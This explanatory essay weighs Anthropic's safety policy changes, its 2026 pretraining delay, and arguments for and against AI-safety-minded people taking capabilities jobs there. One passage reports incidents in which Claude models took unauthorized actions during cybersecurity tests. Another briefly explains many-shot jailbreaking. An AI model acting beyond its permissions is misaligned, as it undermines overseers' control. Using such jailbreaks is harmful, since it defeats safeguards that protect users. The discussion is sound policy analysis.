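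They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable alarm, because a company gives something up when it pauses. If a company admits in a report that the risk is too high but goes ahead anyway, the report is unlikely to get the same reaction.

Joseph's test doesn't settle the question. Version 3.0 arguably added risk, but plenty of informed people thought it was sensible, so it doesn't meet his condition that everyone should find the change silly. The test also doesn't address Habryka's complaint that a company can be right to drop a promise and still deserve to lose trust for having made it.

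### The delay of November 2026

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which its models had acted without permission during cybersecurity tests. The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic had resumed most of the training by September.

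On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard than the company could then meet. The delay applies to the start of training, and Anthropic's existing models remain on sale.

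*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

This resembles the pause Joseph said Anthropic should take to work on safety and security if it couldn't secure a model. Version 3.0 didn't promise to stop in that case, although a later revision made clear that the company remained free to pause. But Joseph had imagined a pause backed by published tests showing catastrophic abilities, along with a call for everyone else to stop. Amodei didn't attribute the delay to a failed test. He asked for laws to slow the industry down, but still calls a general pause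 "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six weeks will delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He wants companies to pause that research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He thinks more highly of another measure in Amodei's essay, a trial rule that Anthropic must wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors. He estimates that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the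 full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

One LessWrong reader wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for carrying on as before. A third pointed to the staff Anthropic had moved, a sacrifice that a mere change of schedule would not involve.

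In his April review of version 3.0, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". Six weeks is short for an extended pause, and if Lifland is right, the delay slows Anthropic's progress only a little. A long extension in January would come much closer to meeting the condition. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but he still considers its safety standards "woefully inadequate".

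## Should people worried about AI risk do capabilities work at Anthropic?

The RSP governs what Anthropic does with a capable model, and Joseph's job is to produce one. A person can think the policy is sensible and still believe that nobody should help build the models it applies to. Mowshowitz took roughly this position in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin from earlier in 2024, and Wiblin asked Joseph to respond to him.

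### The case against taking these jobs

Mowshowitz believes that advanced AI could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. In his view, anyone who makes the next frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) arrive sooner leaves less time to find out. He guessed that hundreds of people, or perhaps a few thousand, were doing this directly. He thought they were doing a bad thing, though he didn't call them bad people, and he urged anyone who shared his fears to work almost anywhere else. He had no objection to safety jobs at the companies building these models, provided the safety work was real.

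Wiblin replied that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one extra person makes less difference to capabilities. Someone who spent a few years on capabilities and then moved to safety might do more good than harm. Mowshowitz answered that the teams building frontier models are small. Joseph's team had just over 40 people, so one more would increase its size by a little over 2%.

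Wiblin then asked Mowshowitz whether it would be good for OpenAI's capabilities and alignment teams to each gain one equally able person. Mowshowitz guessed that it would be bad. He reasoned that alignment researchers cooperate across organisations, so a new one joins a large common pool, while a leading capabilities team advances more or less alone. Wiblin suspected that the trade would be good, but both were relying on hunches.

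Mowshowitz also distrusted any plan to switch later. He argued that people absorb a company's culture more than they expect, so they may no longer want to switch, and the company may not let them. He compared the plan to working for the tobacco company Philip Morris to do good afterwards.

Joseph largely agreed that career capital, meaning skills and reputation built up for later use, is a poor reason to take such a job. He told 80,000 Hours that perhaps tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, compared with thousands by 2024. He had become better at the work since then, but thought he probably had far more potential for impact at the start. The field is also so new that people can contribute without years of study. And if someone expects AGI in five years, two years of preparation would use up much of that time.

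The same figures count against him in another way. If one person could do so much good in 2021 because the field was tiny, one person could also speed it up a lot, and Joseph was then making Anthropic's training faster.

### Does safety research need better models?

Joseph argues for capabilities work on the basis of its direct impact. He doesn't see safety and capabilities as separate tracks racing each other, because a lot of safety research depends on advances in capabilities. His example was many-shot jailbreaking, where someone fills a very long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies it. Anthropic's researchers could study this only because they had models that accepted very long prompts. But longer prompts also made the attack possible, so some of the safety research that an advance allows is needed only because of that advance.

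Wiblin objected that researchers still had much more to learn from Claude 2 and Claude 3, so Anthropic didn't need to train Claude 4 for their sake. Joseph agreed that there was plenty left to do, but argued that researchers can target their work better as they get closer to AGI. He expected the last year before AGI to bring the best-targeted safety research and the most time pressure. Some of the work has to start early because each step depends on the one before.

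That is a good reason to have safety researchers at a leading company when the last year comes, but not to bring that year forward. Earlier AGI would leave less time for the slow work that Joseph says has to come first. One of the results he was most excited about needed both time and a modern model. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, began with single-layer toy models and took several years to work up to the ones customers use. By 2024 it could find the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude and turn it up, which made Claude keep talking about the bridge.

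Faster AI development might reduce risk if it prevents a "hardware overhang." If AI companies held back while the world's supply of computing power kept growing, a later developer could use all of it at once, and the most dangerous stretch of progress would go by very quickly. Mowshowitz gave this argument some weight, though not enough to change his mind, and Joseph didn't rely on it.

### What the safety team's help showed

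Joseph said one experience had helped convince him he was "maybe not doing evil". Early in the work on Claude 3 Opus, his team had what he called a major fire, with several problems coming up at once and nobody free to take on a critical research project. During a staff retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his team worked on the problem for the next two weeks.

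The story is good evidence that the safety team sincerely thought Anthropic had to stay at the frontier, since they gave up two weeks of their own research to help. It's much weaker evidence that they were right, because people who think frontier models do more harm than good are unlikely to join Anthropic's safety team, or to stay on it. Joseph could therefore expect the colleagues he asked to agree even if the work wasn't good for the world.

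*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how hard it can be to disagree from inside the company. Vendrov had a junior role at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023. Anthropic had told him that he could help decide how to put its models to beneficial use, but he found most of the decisions already made. The company was pursuing customers who wanted to automate things like customer support, because the revenue would help it raise money for bigger models and more research. He felt that this wasn't what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments, and he concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

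Vendrov wrote from memory and warns that he is describing one person's experience of a much smaller company. He found its leaders very responsive to criticism. But a newcomer who loses every argument to brilliant colleagues may be wrong, or may just be outnumbered by people with more practice arguing their side. Joseph once lost every debate about superintelligence to people at GiveWell, and came to agree with them.

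### Would the race slow down without Anthropic?

Joseph suggested imagining that Anthropic disappeared, or that it dissolved and its staff joined its competitors. He doubted that those competitors would slow down and become much more careful. If he thought they would, he said, Anthropic would probably be doing something wrong. He accepted that Anthropic's models put some pressure on competitors, but said commercial pressure had been so strong since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 that he couldn't tell how much Anthropic added.

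Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, made the argument more forcefully when he spoke to Wiblin that July. He said that many of those in the AI race don't want to slow down, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they don't mind them. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, these competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. He therefore rejected the comparison many people make between the race and littering, where everyone would be better off if everyone stopped, so each person ought to stop.

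Karnofsky also considered what would happen if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He expected AI progress to slow slightly, mostly because fewer people would be working on it. He would like slower progress, other things being equal, but thought that losing those people's influence would do more harm than the delay would do good. He is hardly neutral, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

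He concedes part of Mowshowitz's case. Competitors may not slow down if Anthropic leaves, but the field as a whole loses the work Anthropic's people were doing. The two disagree about how much a small delay is worth compared with the good a safety-minded company can do.

The argument was also weaker when Anthropic's founders began. Some critics call them "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who sped AI up and gave flawed safety arguments for doing so. Several founders had worked on the scaling laws, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The critics say hardly anyone else was ready to spend so much on scaling at the time, and that the success of these models drew other companies in. The founders' defence is that someone would have done it soon anyway. Joseph said there was less commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so one group's choices probably made more difference then. The charge is strongest against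 the people who built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and applies much less to someone who joins a field of thousands today.

### "Someone else will just do it"

Wiblin asked Joseph whether there was any work at Anthropic he would be wary of contributing to. Joseph said there was none, and that if he thought a project was bad for the world, he would write a document making his case and send it to the person in charge. He said that refusing to take part would achieve little, because a colleague would do the work instead.

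That may often be true of a single task inside a company. But Joseph's defence of the RSP relied on refusal, since he said he and his team would not train a model in breach of it. A whole team is harder to replace than one person, so how much a refusal achieves depends on how many others would join in.

The argument is even weaker as a reason to take a job in the first place. If a company has a fixed number of posts and you are 10% more productive than the next candidate, it loses only a tenth of one worker's output when you turn the job down. But if it would hire anyone good enough and can't find enough such people, it loses a whole worker. Mowshowitz thought the leading companies were short of good candidates in this way, and Joseph gave that view some support by naming people and time as Anthropic's main bottlenecks.

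80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) takes the same view. High salaries and quick hiring suggest that talent is scarce, and a company that offers you a job presumably expects you to do it better than the next candidate, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. The guide adds that common-sense morality counts against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would certainly do it.

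### A good company and a harmful extra job

Joseph preferred to judge Anthropic as a whole, including its safety research, its policy work, its effect on competitors and how its products help people. Wiblin pointed out that this is a different question from what one person's work on Claude 3 adds, and Joseph agreed that you could also consider the marginal effect. A new employee makes Anthropic slightly more capable, so he would ask whether the world would be on a better path if Anthropic had better models, and on a worse one if its models were significantly worse.

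The two comparisons can give opposite answers. In this invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic, and the figures are percentage-point changes in that chance.

| Invented case | Safety benefits | Harm from speeding up AI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic as a whole | −3 | +2 | −1 (risk falls to 19%) |
| One more pretraining researcher, when Anthropic is already at the frontier | −0.001 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
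| One more pretraining researcher, when Anthropic is about to fall behind | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.002 |

In the first row, Anthropic makes the world safer. Most of that benefit comes from having a frontier model at all, which lets its researchers study one and makes governments and competitors pay attention. Once Anthropic has one, a slightly better model adds little to those benefits but still speeds up the race, so the extra researcher in the second row does harm. In the third row, the same researcher does good by helping to preserve those benefits.

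Joseph's story about Opus resembles the third row, since his team was struggling to release a model. By April 2026, Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's models clearly the frontier and thought the company was arguably in the lead. Anthropic might now lose some ground and still keep most of its safety benefits, which makes the second row more plausible than it was in 2024. But a lead of a few months can disappear quickly, and Anthropic's chief executive argues that being in front has its own benefits.

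### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's theory of change a "Race to the Top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

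The RSP is the best-known example. According to 80,000 Hours, it seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published similar frameworks within about a year. But Anthropic's example can also lower standards. Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, though he thinks its record supports the strategy overall. He also says it has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead.

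### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

A company that only kept up with its competitors could easily answer Mowshowitz, because it could study frontier models without speeding up the frontier's progress. Some people say Anthropic led them to expect it would only keep up.

- Ruben Bloom, a longtime member of the LessWrong community, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company "commits to not push the frontier". They were defending their decision to work there.
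- Habryka also believed there was a promise. He later questioned many employees about what he saw as a breach of it, and many of them disagreed. He admits that most of the evidence is private, so outsiders can't easily judge it.
- Mowshowitz had the same impression, but accepts that Anthropic may never have strictly promised anything and that the message may have changed as people passed it on.

Others who talked to the company in those years heard something vaguer, such as that it would think carefully about when to release its models. Some understood that it would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. According to Mowshowitz, the response to the complaints was to deny that Anthropic ever made such a promise. He thinks this misses the point, because the company should have known what people believed and that they were making major life decisions based on it.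 He saw no sign that anyone corrected them.

Anthropic held back at least once, when Amodei decided in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, not to release a powerful model. Futurism treats the episode as part of the legend the company has built about itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, takes such steps as a sign that its reluctance was real, even though it didn't last. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he finds some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed to holding back. If it broke such a commitment, he says, people should have less confidence in its other safety promises. But he thinks breaking a commitment is different from benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way.

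That seems right as a judgement of Anthropic's honesty. But someone who took a capabilities job in 2022 expecting the company to stay just behind the leaders still ended up helping to advance the frontier, whether or not anyone broke a promise.

### Joining with reservations

Carlsmith's essay mainly explains why he took the job. He thinks the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future is in the double digits, in percent. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, only the likelihood that someone else will build superintelligence could justify trying. One reader commented that the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

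He joined Anthropic because he thought working there might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also believes the company probably does more good than harm, although he is less sure than he would like. Like Joseph, he thinks the world would be worse without Anthropic, but he adds that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. Anthropic employs many people who care about safety, and some of them might be more useful in government or at a nonprofit. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple it commercially.

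Carlsmith thinks that whether a person should work at Anthropic depends on the particular job as well as the company's overall effect. As a first approximation, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company does harm. But a particular job can be an exception. For example, Perez and Hubinger's safety work at Anthropic seems good to him whatever the company's overall effect. Carlsmith's own job is to help design Claude's character. Pretraining is much harder to defend as an exception, because its purpose is to strengthen the company's models.

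### Checks before taking a job

Joseph didn't tell people simply to trust Anthropic. He advised anyone considering capabilities work to think through how it would affect the world when someone eventually trains AGI, and to keep reconsidering. He suggested some specific checks:

- Ask people at the company how their capabilities work leads to a better outcome, and decide whether you agree.
- Ask its safety team, and safety researchers elsewhere, whether they think taking the job is a good idea.
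- Look at the company's track record and governance, and ask whether you are confident it will follow its theory of change for the next five years.

The outside researchers matter most here because they haven't already chosen to work at the company. But they may disagree with each other. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects 11 answers from experts on whether to take roles that advance capabilities, and Wiblin told Mowshowitz that people whose judgement he respects are "all across the map" on the question. The five-year test is also demanding. Joseph spent much of the interview defending Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped less than two years later.

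Mowshowitz's advice has something in common with Joseph's. He made a partial exception for Anthropic, saying that a person could reasonably consider a job there after talking to its staff and examining what they do. But he also said the person must be willing to quit immediately if the company asks for something that isn't actually good, a condition that Joseph's checks don't include.

80,000 Hours still describes its advice as "it's complicated". It revised *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in August 2024 because events of the previous year had made it more worried about these companies. It thinks a reasonable rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, with exceptions, including for an unusually responsible company. The guide says that training larger models on more data is probably the biggest source of acceleration, and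 this closely matches Joseph's job. It treats later stages of training as less of a concern, but that distinction is much weaker now that reinforcement learning accounts for so much of what new models can do.

80,000 Hours warns that high pay, and shares that reward people for staying, keep some employees in jobs they think they should quit. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe, and saying so could cost him a lot of money.
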